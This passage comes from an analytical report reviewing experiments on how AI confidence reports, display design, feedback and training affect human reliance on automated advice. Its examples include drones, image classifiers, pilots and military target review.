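Trust ratings for the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher when it gave genuine forecasts, but neither difference was statistically significant. Ratings were about one standard deviation higher for the robot that drove well. A companion paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports in its abstract that the forecasts increased trust. The behavioural result is more useful, because people who changed how they used the robot benefited even when their trust ratings stayed the same.

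Participants also tended to follow the forecast whether or not it was accurate. They did not seem to judge the robot separately from the forecast, so their reliance on the robot could only be as good as the forecast. The forecasts may have been too optimistic, because the paper describes software that simulated the robot's normal driving, while the robot moved at random half the time.

Participants without a forecast weren't told how often the robot succeeded, and knowing its average success rate might have provided some of the same benefit. The forecast also gave its recipients information about terrain they couldn't see, and Conlon and colleagues think this hint about the task's difficulty may explain the extra aborts. A forecast would probably help less if the operator already had a full map, because both would draw on the same information.

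A forecast from before the trip can also go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested software that updates the forecast during the task. In ten runs with a real wheeled robot, the researchers put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, and after new simulations its reported confidence was "very bad". The supervisor drove it around the box and returned control, the report changed to "very good", and the robot finished the trip.

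This shows that the software works, but it doesn't test whether updated forecasts help. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what to expect, and there were no runs without the forecast for comparison. The robot had also stopped in front of a box, so most supervisors with a camera view would have known something was wrong. Updated forecasts would be more valuable when the problem isn't visible, as when a sensor is slowly failing. Conlon and colleagues say full studies with human participants are still needed.

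### Requests for help based on confidence

A machine can also use its confidence estimate to decide when to ask for help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. Each participant worked through 50 pictures of animals and vehicles with each of two image classifiers, both of which were right 80 per cent of the time. For each picture, the screen showed either a request for assistance or a message that none was necessary, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label it. Participants saw the classifier's label and confidence score only afterwards.

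The two classifiers differed in how they estimated their confidence. One used its ordinary softmax probability. The other used a separate neural network that the researchers had trained to predict whether a label was right. These were the results for the first eight participants:

| Average per 50 pictures | Softmax confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the participant let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
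| Right labels that the participant needlessly replaced | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 90% | 95% |

Each classifier got about 10 of the 50 pictures wrong. Participants caught roughly 5 of these errors with the softmax estimate and 8 with the trained one, and they labelled about 12 pictures with the trained estimate instead of 15. They therefore rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, as they should with a good confidence report. The other eight participants showed a similar pattern.

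Trust ratings were about 34 per cent higher for the classifier with trained confidence in the first group and 52 per cent higher in the second, although both classifiers were equally accurate. Warmsley and colleagues describe the rise as a by-product of better calibration. Participants who judged accuracy alone should have rated both classifiers the same, so they apparently also valued appropriate requests for help. That is reasonable, but a commander couldn't tell from a higher rating whether a machine makes fewer mistakes or warns about them better.

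The study also used a model to predict each participant's trust rating from the classifier's accuracy, its confidence and whether the participant had been responding to its requests. The predictions were typically within about two points on a 100-point scale. For the second group of participants, the software used this prediction to help decide when to request assistance.

But the software used the trust prediction with both classifiers, so the experiment can't show whether the prediction improved anything. The first group worked without it and still benefited from the better confidence estimate. With that group, the software requested help whenever its confidence was below a threshold. It lowered the threshold by five points when a participant ignored a request and raised it by the same amount when a participant stepped in unprompted. This could be risky in a headquarters, where an officer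 who ignored requests because of a heavy workload would receive fewer of them, just when errors were most likely to go unnoticed.

The study had other limits. Both conditions included a confidence estimate, so the study shows the value of a better estimate over a worse one, but not of having one at all. The participants all had experience with AI. They could also easily recognise a cat or a ship, and might have scored close to 100 per cent by labelling every picture themselves. In that case the machine saved them effort but did not improve on their own accuracy. Target identification is much harder, and an operator asked for help may not know the answer either. The researchers work for HRL and have a patent application pending on the technology.

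Other evidence on correcting trust directly is less encouraging. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback designed to calibrate trust did not help people use an automated aid more accurately, but making the aid more transparent did. The HRL participants may have gained more from knowing which pictures to look at than from any adjustment of their general trust.

### Tests with military systems

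The experiments with clear comparison conditions differ in who took part and what they showed:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Reported trust | Reliance | Task outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | Overall reliability only | Not reported, but estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer | Pilots more often reversed a failing response | Fewer stalls |
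| Price | Users of software for choosing drug plans | No display | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Spain and Bliss | 41 students | No aid | Not reported | Followed the reported percentage | More false alarms at 75 per cent, overall accuracy not reported |
| Conlon and colleagues (2022) | 155 people online | No forecast | No significant difference | More manual driving after poor forecasts | Fewer failures, more aborted trips |
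| Warmsley and colleagues | 16 engineers and scientists | A worse confidence estimate | Higher | Fewer needless takeovers and missed errors | 95 per cent accuracy, against 90 |

McGuirl and Sarter's study is the only one in the table that used operators trained for the task, and the only one that compared confidence information with a plain statement of average reliability. It is twenty years old, and its pilots were dealing with icing in a civilian setting, with no enemy who might try to deceive the aid.

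*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) has since tested uncertainty information on software closer to what armed forces now use. Users watched a simulated battle on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map display, while software identified targets. The researchers paused the battle at decision points to measure how well users understood the situation. Users understood it best when a label beside each target showed the probability that its identification was correct, and less well when they had to move the cursor over a dot to see it. The researchers acknowledge that they had few users and tested only two ways of showing uncertainty. Better understanding also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

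Every participant in Scielzo and Lin's drone experiment received a confidence score. A follow-up with military pilots could provide better evidence if researchers gave one group the scores and told another only how often the drones' sensors are right.

Such a test would take many simulator hours if the advice were realistically accurate. With five contacts per 15-minute mission and a system that was wrong about one contact in ten, a pilot would need about two and a half hours to encounter five errors. Each group of twenty pilots would then encounter about 100 errors, enough to detect a difference of roughly 20 percentage points in the share they caught, but probably not a much smaller one. Making the system wrong more often, as Scielzo and Lin did, would save time but probably also keep the pilots unusually alert.

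## Why a confidence report can fail to help

Updated confidence information helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots in icing, but Price's confidence displays did nothing for people choosing drug plans. A simple model shows what a confidence report needs in order to help. Suppose a system assigns each of 100 aircraft to one of four types and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". It marks 80 as sure and gets 95 per cent of them right, which is 76. It marks 20 as unsure and gets 45 per cent of those right, which is 9. An operator who accepted every answer would end up with 85 correct identifications. (The model needs more than two types. With only two, an operator could reverse the unsure answers and be right 55 per cent of the time.)

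An operator who can identify 70 per cent of the aircraft the machine marks as unsure should take them over. The operator would get 14 of them right instead of the machine's 9. The team's total is then 90, compared with 85 for the machine alone. The gain is the share of cases the operator takes over, multiplied by the difference between the operator's accuracy and the machine's on those cases. Here that is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.45), or 5 percentage points.

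| What happens | Right answers the operator accepts | Right answers the operator gives | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts everything | 85 of 100 | none | 85 |
| Operator takes over the unsure cases and is 70% accurate on them | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 |
| Operator takes them over but is only 45% accurate on them | 76 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 85 |
| Machine marks every case as sure | 85 of 100 | none | 85 |
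| Machine marks 20 cases as unsure at random | 68 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |

The calculation depends on the operator's accuracy on the marked aircraft, not on all aircraft. An operator who identifies 80 per cent of all aircraft but only 45 per cent of those the system is unsure about adds nothing, while one who is weaker overall can add a lot. The last row assumes that the operator is also 70 per cent accurate on the randomly marked cases. A bad warning can then be worse than none, because the operator replaces answers that were mostly right.

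### Cases that are hard for both

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to judge from census data whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer and then chose between it and the machine's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the machine was right about similar individuals, figures the researchers had checked for accuracy. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of machine confidence between 50 and 100 per cent, so participants saw more cases in which the machine was unsure than they would have in a random sample.

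Participants who saw the confidence figures used the machine's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. Those who didn't see them used it about equally often at every confidence level. By this measure the figures made reliance better calibrated, but they did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers.

The confidence reports probably didn't help because participants had little to add. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 75 per cent for the machine, and they were less accurate than the machine even in its lowest confidence band. The cases that were hard for the machine were hard for people too. The task also left little room for improvement, because a machine choosing between two answers is still right about 55 per cent of the time in its lowest band. Someone who got 65 per cent right in that band would have raised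 the overall score by only 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some participants a fact that the machine lacked, the individual's marital status. This made no significant difference, but the fact can't have been very useful, since the machine's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point without it. Military writers often argue that people bring context that machines lack, and this experiment is a reason to ask how much that context improves decisions in the doubtful cases. An officer looking at the same blurred image as the classifier may have nothing to add, but one who can radio a nearby unit and ask where its vehicles are may find the machine's hardest cases easy.

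The wider literature on whether people and AI do better together than either does alone is discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Improving on people alone is the easier result to get. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that many studies achieved it by giving people advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, so people could have improved just by always following it.

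When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, so someone working with a better machine had to give up most of their own answers to equal it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to doubt the machine. In one study they describe, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. Its help raised people's accuracy from 81 to 90 per cent at classifying birds, and from 55 to 69 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the reviews, people would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers.

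These results did not differ significantly between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not. That is fair evidence against assuming that any confidence score will help, but weak evidence against accurate scores, because the analysis compares different experiments and groups accurate scores with poor ones. The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Results in those conditions tended to be better, though the difference was uncertain.

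### Scores that are too high or too low

In the worked model, the operator takes over the unsure cases because they know the machine gets only 45 per cent of them right. If the display reported 75 per cent for those cases instead, an operator who expects to get 70 per cent right would leave them to the machine. The 5-point gain would then disappear, even though the system still ranked those cases below the others.

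Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when scores are wrong in this way. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People were right about 65 per cent of the time unaided. Each participant had the help of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60 per cent for one group, 70 per cent for another and 80 per cent for the third.

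| Average stated confidence | Participants who correctly judged that the scores were too low or too high | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | not applicable | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in the confidence scores removed roughly 40 per cent of the benefit. People with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice, and people with the underconfident one rejected more of its right advice. Most participants in both groups thought the scores were about right. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people with accurate scores, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

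The participants understandably missed the ten-point error. They had ten practice photographs and never learned the correct answers, so they could only compare the AI with their own guesses. Even with the answers, ten cases would have been too few to reveal an error of that size.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants, telling them in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showing them the right answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem. But the gain in accuracy barely changed, at 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one. The warning made people doubt the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice than before, but they also rejected more of its right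 advice.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points, so anyone who took the example as a guide would have corrected too far. An armed force that tells its operators only that a system "tends to be overconfident" risks the same result, because the operators know which way to adjust but not by how much.

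### Scores that don't pick out the errors

A formula for the team's accuracy shows how it depends on the machine's discrimination. Let *m* be the machine's accuracy and *c* the operator's accuracy on the cases they take over. Let *a* be the share of the machine's right answers that it marks as doubtful and *b* the share of its wrong answers that it marks as doubtful. The team's accuracy is then

*c* × [*m·a* + (1 − *m*)·*b*] + *m* × (1 − *a*).

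The part in square brackets is the share of cases the operator takes over. The other term is the share of cases in which the machine was right and the operator accepted its answer. In the worked model, *a* is 9 out of 85 and *b* is 11 out of 15, which gives 0.14 + 0.76, or 0.90. If the machine marked cases at random, *a* and *b* would be equal, and taking over cases would help only if the operator were more accurate than the machine on average.

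Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a more general version, in which the machine gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 and the person uses their own answer when the score is below the point where the two are equally likely to be right. They tested it on 110 people, who each watched 100 three-second animations of falling dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. After answering, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, could change their answer, and then learned the correct one. The researchers assigned each person to one of five AIs, four of which were equally accurate.

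| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People before advice | People after advice | Best accuracy by the formula (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The estimates in the last column use the researchers' formula and assume that a person has a 55 per cent chance of being right on every animation. People gained more from the AI as its discrimination improved, meaning that its scores better separated right answers from wrong ones, even though it was no more accurate. Their results came within about 4 points of the formula's predictions. The machine in the worked model has a discrimination of 0.81 on the same scale. This is the clearest evidence that a good confidence report improves decisions, because the researchers randomly assigned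 people to AIs that differed only in discrimination.

People using the least accurate AI did as well as those using any other. An armed force that chose between these systems on accuracy alone would reject that AI for one that left its users 5 to 11 points worse off. But accuracy matters more as the operator gets worse at the task. A person who is only guessing should always follow the machine, so the machine's discrimination doesn't matter.

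The experiment favoured confidence reports in one respect, because the cases where the AI had low confidence were no harder for people than the others. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others. In Zhang and colleagues' income task, people also saw accurate confidence scores, but they did worse on the cases that were hard for the machine. Battlefield identification is probably closer to the income task when the operator and the machine depend on the same sensor.

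In a less controlled experiment, reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. They called a label "calibrated" if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the statistical sense. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the 8 puzzles with such labels, but by only 2 points on the 7 puzzles where the label was high on a wrong answer or low on a right one.

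The labels strongly influenced participants, although they were right in only 8 of 15 cases, hardly better than a coin toss. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they mostly kept their own answer if the label was low and mostly changed it if the label was high. Fregosi and colleagues think participants partly noticed when the labels were wrong, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the label was right (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09). That difference is small next to the gap between ratings for high and low labels (2.48 and 1.87). Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles.

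Many systems fail in a simpler way, by being confident about everything. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored an image classifier and did better when its confidence tracked its accuracy than when its confidence was always high. It is less clear how common the problem is among language models. Li and Steyvers examined 102 variants of older open models on multiple-choice tests and found that the models varied widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Some models with low accuracy still separated them well.

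### Numbers that people ignore or misread

Even a good confidence score doesn't help if the operator doesn't act on it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied a model's stated accuracy and the confidence it gave for each prediction. Before participants had seen how well the model did, its confidence clearly affected how much they believed a prediction, but it had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the model, how often they switched to its answer or how much they said they trusted it. People can apparently adjust their opinion in response to a score and still decide much as they would have without it. The result for switching was close to significant, and Zhang and colleagues' participants did switch more often when confidence was high, so the evidence doesn't show that people always ignore the score.

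People may also act on a reported confidence but perceive it as higher or lower than it is. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used the theory's standard formula to estimate how people perceive a reported percentage. With the parameter value they chose for Americans, the formula gives a perceived value of about 79 per cent for a reported 90 per cent, and about 68 for a reported 80.

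Such a misreading matters most when the machine's accuracy is close to the operator's. An operator who expects to be right 70 per cent of the time, and who reads a reported confidence of 80 per cent as 68, would take over cases that the machine handles better and lose 10 correct answers in every 100 of them. The same misreading does no harm in the worked model, because the operator reads 95 per cent as about 86 and 45 as about 43, and the operator's own 70 still falls between them.

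Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people a series of rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Ordinary calibration was not enough to bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. A further correction, which raised high percentages so that people would perceive them correctly, did bring them closer. A similar experiment on loan approvals gave the same result. Trust ratings did not differ between the methods. The original forecasts were only about 9 points off on average, so calibration could not improve them much. It is also unclear whether anyone made better decisions, because people can reasonably differ on how much risk of rain justifies cancelling.

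The correction means deliberately reporting 90 per cent for something that happens 80 per cent of the time. Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people did better with an AI that overstated its confidence. In Li and colleagues' study, however, participants lost much of their gain when the AI overstated its confidence. Overstatement may help people who would otherwise undervalue good advice and hurt those who take the number literally. A headquarters would have both kinds of reader, and software that uses the number without adjusting it, so inflating the number would be a risky way to improve decisions.

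Readers may treat a chatbot's fluent writing as a confidence report. Li and Steyvers cite 2025 work by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people identified a language model's right answers more accurately when its explanations conveyed its confidence well. Explanations that always sound equally sure don't give readers this help.

Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people with no other information about a model's performance may judge it by whether it agrees with them when they feel confident. This is a poor test if people and the machine make the same mistakes. For example, an operator who confidently misidentifies a type of aircraft will trust a machine more if it makes the same error.

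### One operator and several machines

None of these experiments tested one person supervising several machines under time pressure. Scielzo and Lin's pilots directed four drones, but they saw a single combined score for each contact. Applying the worked model to this situation is therefore inference, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose an operator supervises four systems like the one in the worked model, each identifying 100 aircraft an hour and marking 20 of them as unsure. If a proper look takes a minute, the operator can take over only 60 of the 80 unsure aircraft, which adds 15 correct identifications and gives a team accuracy of about 89 per cent instead of 90. With ten systems there would be 200 unsure aircraft, but the operator could still add only 15 correct identifications, and accuracy would be 86.5 per cent, 1.5 points above the machines' own. Adding machines raises the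 number of aircraft identified, but the operator's contribution per aircraft shrinks towards zero.

The confidence report would still be worth having, because an operator who was 70 per cent accurate and chose 60 aircraft at random would lose about 9 correct answers. An operator with less time depends more on the report to decide where to spend it, so a misleading report can do more damage.

An operator could also examine all 80 aircraft the machine is unsure about by spending 45 seconds on each. If hurrying cut their accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent, they would gain 12 correct answers instead of 15, and at 50 per cent they would gain only 4. Shaw and Nave's results under a time limit suggest that such a loss of accuracy is a real danger. On these figures, an operator would do better to examine some cases properly and accept the machine's answer on the rest. That may be impossible if commanders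 expect a person to resolve every case, or unacceptable if accepting the answer means firing.

Supervising several machines also makes calibration more important. With a single machine, scores that are all somewhat too high still put the doubtful cases at the bottom of the list. Suppose two systems feed one list, and the operator has time to review 20 cases. The first system reports 65 per cent confidence for its 20 weakest cases and is right in 65 per cent of them. The second reports 75 per cent for its 20 weakest but is right in only 45 per cent. An operator who is 70 per cent accurate and works up from the lowest score would review only the first system's cases and gain 1 correct answer. Reviewing the second system's cases would have gained 5. Two suppliers' systems could each meet a reasonable standard for ranking their own cases and still produce a misleading list when an armed force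 combines them.

Low-confidence cases may also arrive together. If four systems each report low confidence a fifth of the time, for unrelated reasons, all four will do so at once about one time in 600. If heavy jamming causes the low confidence in all four, that could happen as often as one time in five. An exercise without jamming would then underestimate the operator's workload.

Li and Steyvers suggest that when one AI is unsure, the decision-maker could consult another AI or another person. They expect this to help but have not tested it. In the worked model, a second system that was right on 60 per cent of the aircraft the first was unsure about would raise the total from 85 to 88 without taking any of the operator's time. But the second system would have to be good at cases that are hard for the first, which is unlikely if both learned from the same data or depend on the same radar.

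## Training, display design and workflow

Even without machines that report their confidence accurately, armed forces can try to improve operators' decisions by redesigning displays, changing whether the person or the machine answers first, or training operators differently. In the model with 100 aircraft, training that raised the operator's accuracy on the 20 unsure cases from 70 to 80 per cent would increase correct identifications from 90 to 92, with no change to the machine.

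Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulators and online experiments, where participants have time and the experimenter knows the right answer. In combat, operators may not have time, and no one may know the right answer. Crews also rotate, taking what they have learned with them.

### Displays that suggest an action

Five years before McGuirl and Sarter's icing study, Sarter and Schroeder tested two ways of presenting an icing aid's output. They split 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display, which showed what was happening to the aircraft, and one had a command display, which showed what to do about it.

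Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads "tail icing" on the status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. If both displays help about equally when they are right, the status display is the better choice unless the information is always accurate.

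Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, found a similar weakness in route suggestions. Eight helicopter pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology tried to fly the shortest safe route between waypoints while avoiding bad weather. They used a plain map, a map with a suggested route, and a map that marked every safe turning point and the distance it would add.

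The planning software behind the two advanced displays considered only routes with a single turn. On some flights, a shorter route with two turns ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather. On others, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software ignored it. These were the numbers of pilots who chose the best route:

| Display | Gap between two weather areas | New weather area | Total |
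|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Suggested route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Safe turning points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

In the flights with new weather, the suggested route ran straight through it, and the pilots knew the suggestion was wrong. Half of them still flew round the weather on the side the route had favoured, even though that way was longer. A log would record these pilots as having overruled the machine, but their choices show that a wrong recommendation can influence people who have rejected it.

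Pilots nevertheless liked the display with the suggested route best, especially when new weather appeared. Most did not realise that they had chosen worse routes with it. An armed force that picks displays by user preference could easily buy one that leads to worse decisions.

The study had only eight pilots, and the drop in good choices was statistically significant only for the gap between weather areas. The suggested route also had an advantage. On the course without surprise weather, pilots using it never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course, while those with the plain map did so four times and those with the turning points five times. The display of turning points, which some pilots found hard to learn, led to no better choices than the plain map. The study therefore gives stronger evidence against showing a single answer than for adding more information.

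Most of the Air Force's tools for battle managers suggest actions. A display closer to the turning-point map would show which aircraft could reach a target in time and which sensors work in the current weather, and leave the planning to the battle manager. That would be slower, and DASH software is attractive mainly for its speed. When there are only seconds to act, a command may be the only useful output, as with the F-16's automatic pull-up. A status display also gives no protection if the status is wrong, and at Minab it would have wrongly shown a Revolutionary Guard facility.

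### Showing the machine's reasoning

Designers can also keep the recommendation and show what lies behind it. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for this in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It has three levels:

1. The display shows the machine's goal, its current state and its plan.
2. It adds the reasons for the plan, including the constraints the software took into account.
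3. It adds what the software expects to happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with participants who managed a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a plan and an alternative. Its top recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants made better decisions and reported more trust as the display moved up the levels, and their workload and response time did not rise.

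These conditions suited the remedy because the software erred by leaving out information, and participants who saw its reasons could spot what was missing. An operator who has only the machine's own information could not spot such gaps.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the uncertainty information, because the top level introduced it together with the expected outcomes. Stowers and colleagues discussed two experiments from this line of research in 2017. They found that transparency improved decisions, but that showing uncertainty could make people trust the software less and find it harder to use. Lower trust does no harm if it is limited to weak plans, but a display that is harder to use is a problem for an officer with a queue of decisions.

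Explanations help reviewers only if they give the right reasons and reviewers have time to read them. If Maven had shown when the Minab entry was last checked, a reviewer with time to look might have questioned it. A language model's explanation is less dependable, because the model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, and participants still followed most of the wrong answers.

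### Warnings when reliance looks wrong

A display that always shows reasons or confidence competes for attention even when the operator is doing well. Okamura and Yamada proposed in 2020 that software should monitor how the operator uses the machine and give a warning only when that use seems mistaken. Taylor's *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022) describes Okamura and Yamada's rule in terms of three probabilities: the machine's chance of success, the operator's own chance of success, and the operator's estimate of the machine's chance. Operators overtrust the machine if they think it is more likely to succeed than they are when it is actually less likely, and undertrust it if they think it is less likely to succeed when it is actually more likely.

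The software can't directly measure how reliable the operator thinks the automation is, so it infers this from whether the operator hands over the task. Suppose an operator finds 75 per cent of faults by eye, and the automatic inspection finds 90 per cent in clear weather but 50 per cent in fog. If the operator keeps using the automatic inspection in fog, the software gives a warning. If the operator inspects by eye on a clear day, it could suggest the automatic mode.

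Okamura and Yamada tested warnings online with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, in weather that affected the drone's reliability. Simple warnings significantly improved people's choices when they were overtrusting the drone. According to Taylor, each of the four kinds of warning worked better than no warning.

But the rule needs good estimates of how well the machine and the operator will perform in the current conditions. The experimenters had these for the drone because they controlled how weather affected it. In combat, someone would have to estimate performance, and if jamming has degraded a sensor in a way nobody has measured, the software will not give a warning. This remedy therefore shares more of the confidence report's main weakness than it seems to. It takes up less of the operator's attention but, like Maven's new checks, could lead operators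 to take the absence of a warning as approval.

Taylor, who works for a defence contractor, also described early reactions from pilots who tried trust displays in a simulated dogfight, where software flew the aircraft and the pilot could take over. One indicator showed the software's assessment of whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. Pilots found this useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive, which fits Okamura and Yamada's approach. Another showed the percentage chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which proved hard to compute. The software revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display for people to follow it. These were impressions of an unfinished system, with no measure of whether pilots took over at better moments.

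### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An operator who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's has to look at the evidence. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI advice and explanations with designs that forced people to think. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so user preference was again a poor guide to effectiveness.

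Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the friend-or-foe example, moving operator A towards B's habits by having A decide first would reduce both commission errors and correct decisions. The West Point cadets all answered before they saw the advice, so operators whose screens show the label immediately might make more commission errors than the cadets did.

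Much military work leaves too little time for operators to make their own judgment and then compare it with the system's. A Patriot crew with a minute to respond can't do this when identifying a track. Target reviewers have longer, but may not be able to do it for every target on a long list.

Reviewers could judge a random sample of targets before seeing the machine's recommendations. At ten minutes each, 50 targets from a list of 1,000 would take one reviewer a little over eight hours. If 5 per cent of the machine's recommendations were wrong, the sample would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one error. Reviewing it would correct few errors, since it covers only a twentieth of the list, but several disagreements with the machine would give commanders reason to check the rest more closely before the attack. The sample would also show how accurate reviewers are without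 the machine.

### Learning whether the machine was right

None of these changes teaches an operator when to doubt a particular machine. To learn that, people usually need to find out whether its recommendations were right. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis found few studies that gave participants this feedback. It also examined whether feedback mattered more when the machine's recommendations came with explanations.

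| Conditions with explanations | Results pooled | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | 148 | 0.31 standard deviations worse |
| Feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 standard deviations better |

Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations. People plausibly need feedback on outcomes to learn which kinds of explanation go with right answers. Without it, an explanation may make every answer look better supported.

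This evidence is promising but weak. The estimate with feedback is uncertain enough that the true effect could be negative. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, feedback designed to correct people's trust did not help. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had published data from every trial. Participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI over time only when they had useful signals to learn from.

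Military operators often don't learn the outcomes of their decisions, and the outcomes they do learn are a biased sample. Suppose operator A learns the truth only about the labels A followed. A will hear about the 14 commission errors, where A followed a wrong label, but never about the 4 right labels A rejected. Every lesson from this record would be to trust the labels less.

Planting cases with known answers would avoid this problem. Airport security services already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they caught them. A headquarters could similarly add false entries to the target lists that its staff review. A reviewer who saw two a day would see 60 in a month, and catching 45 of them would give a measured catch rate of 75 per cent, give or take about 11 points. The planted cases would also make errors common enough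 for reviewers to keep looking. Because a planted target must never reach a weapon, these cases belong in exercises, or in an early stage of review from which software removes them before anyone can approve a strike.

Crew rotation limits what any one group learns. If a crew identifies five aircraft a day and heavy jamming affects one in ten, it will see about 15 labels under jamming in a month. If the system is right only 60 per cent of the time in those conditions, the crew will see about six errors, enough to become wary. The next crew will start from nothing unless the unit keeps a record of results by condition and passes it on. A software update could make that record out of date.

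### Practising with a machine that fails

Simulator training avoids the problem of unknown outcomes because the instructors know when the machine is wrong. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested such training with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though still not all of it.

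Experiencing a failure may have effects that a lecture can't, since the lesson Skitka's students received reduced only their commission errors. But a laboratory study of 24 people can't show whether people would keep checking more throughout a six-month deployment, or on a night shift with several other jobs to do.

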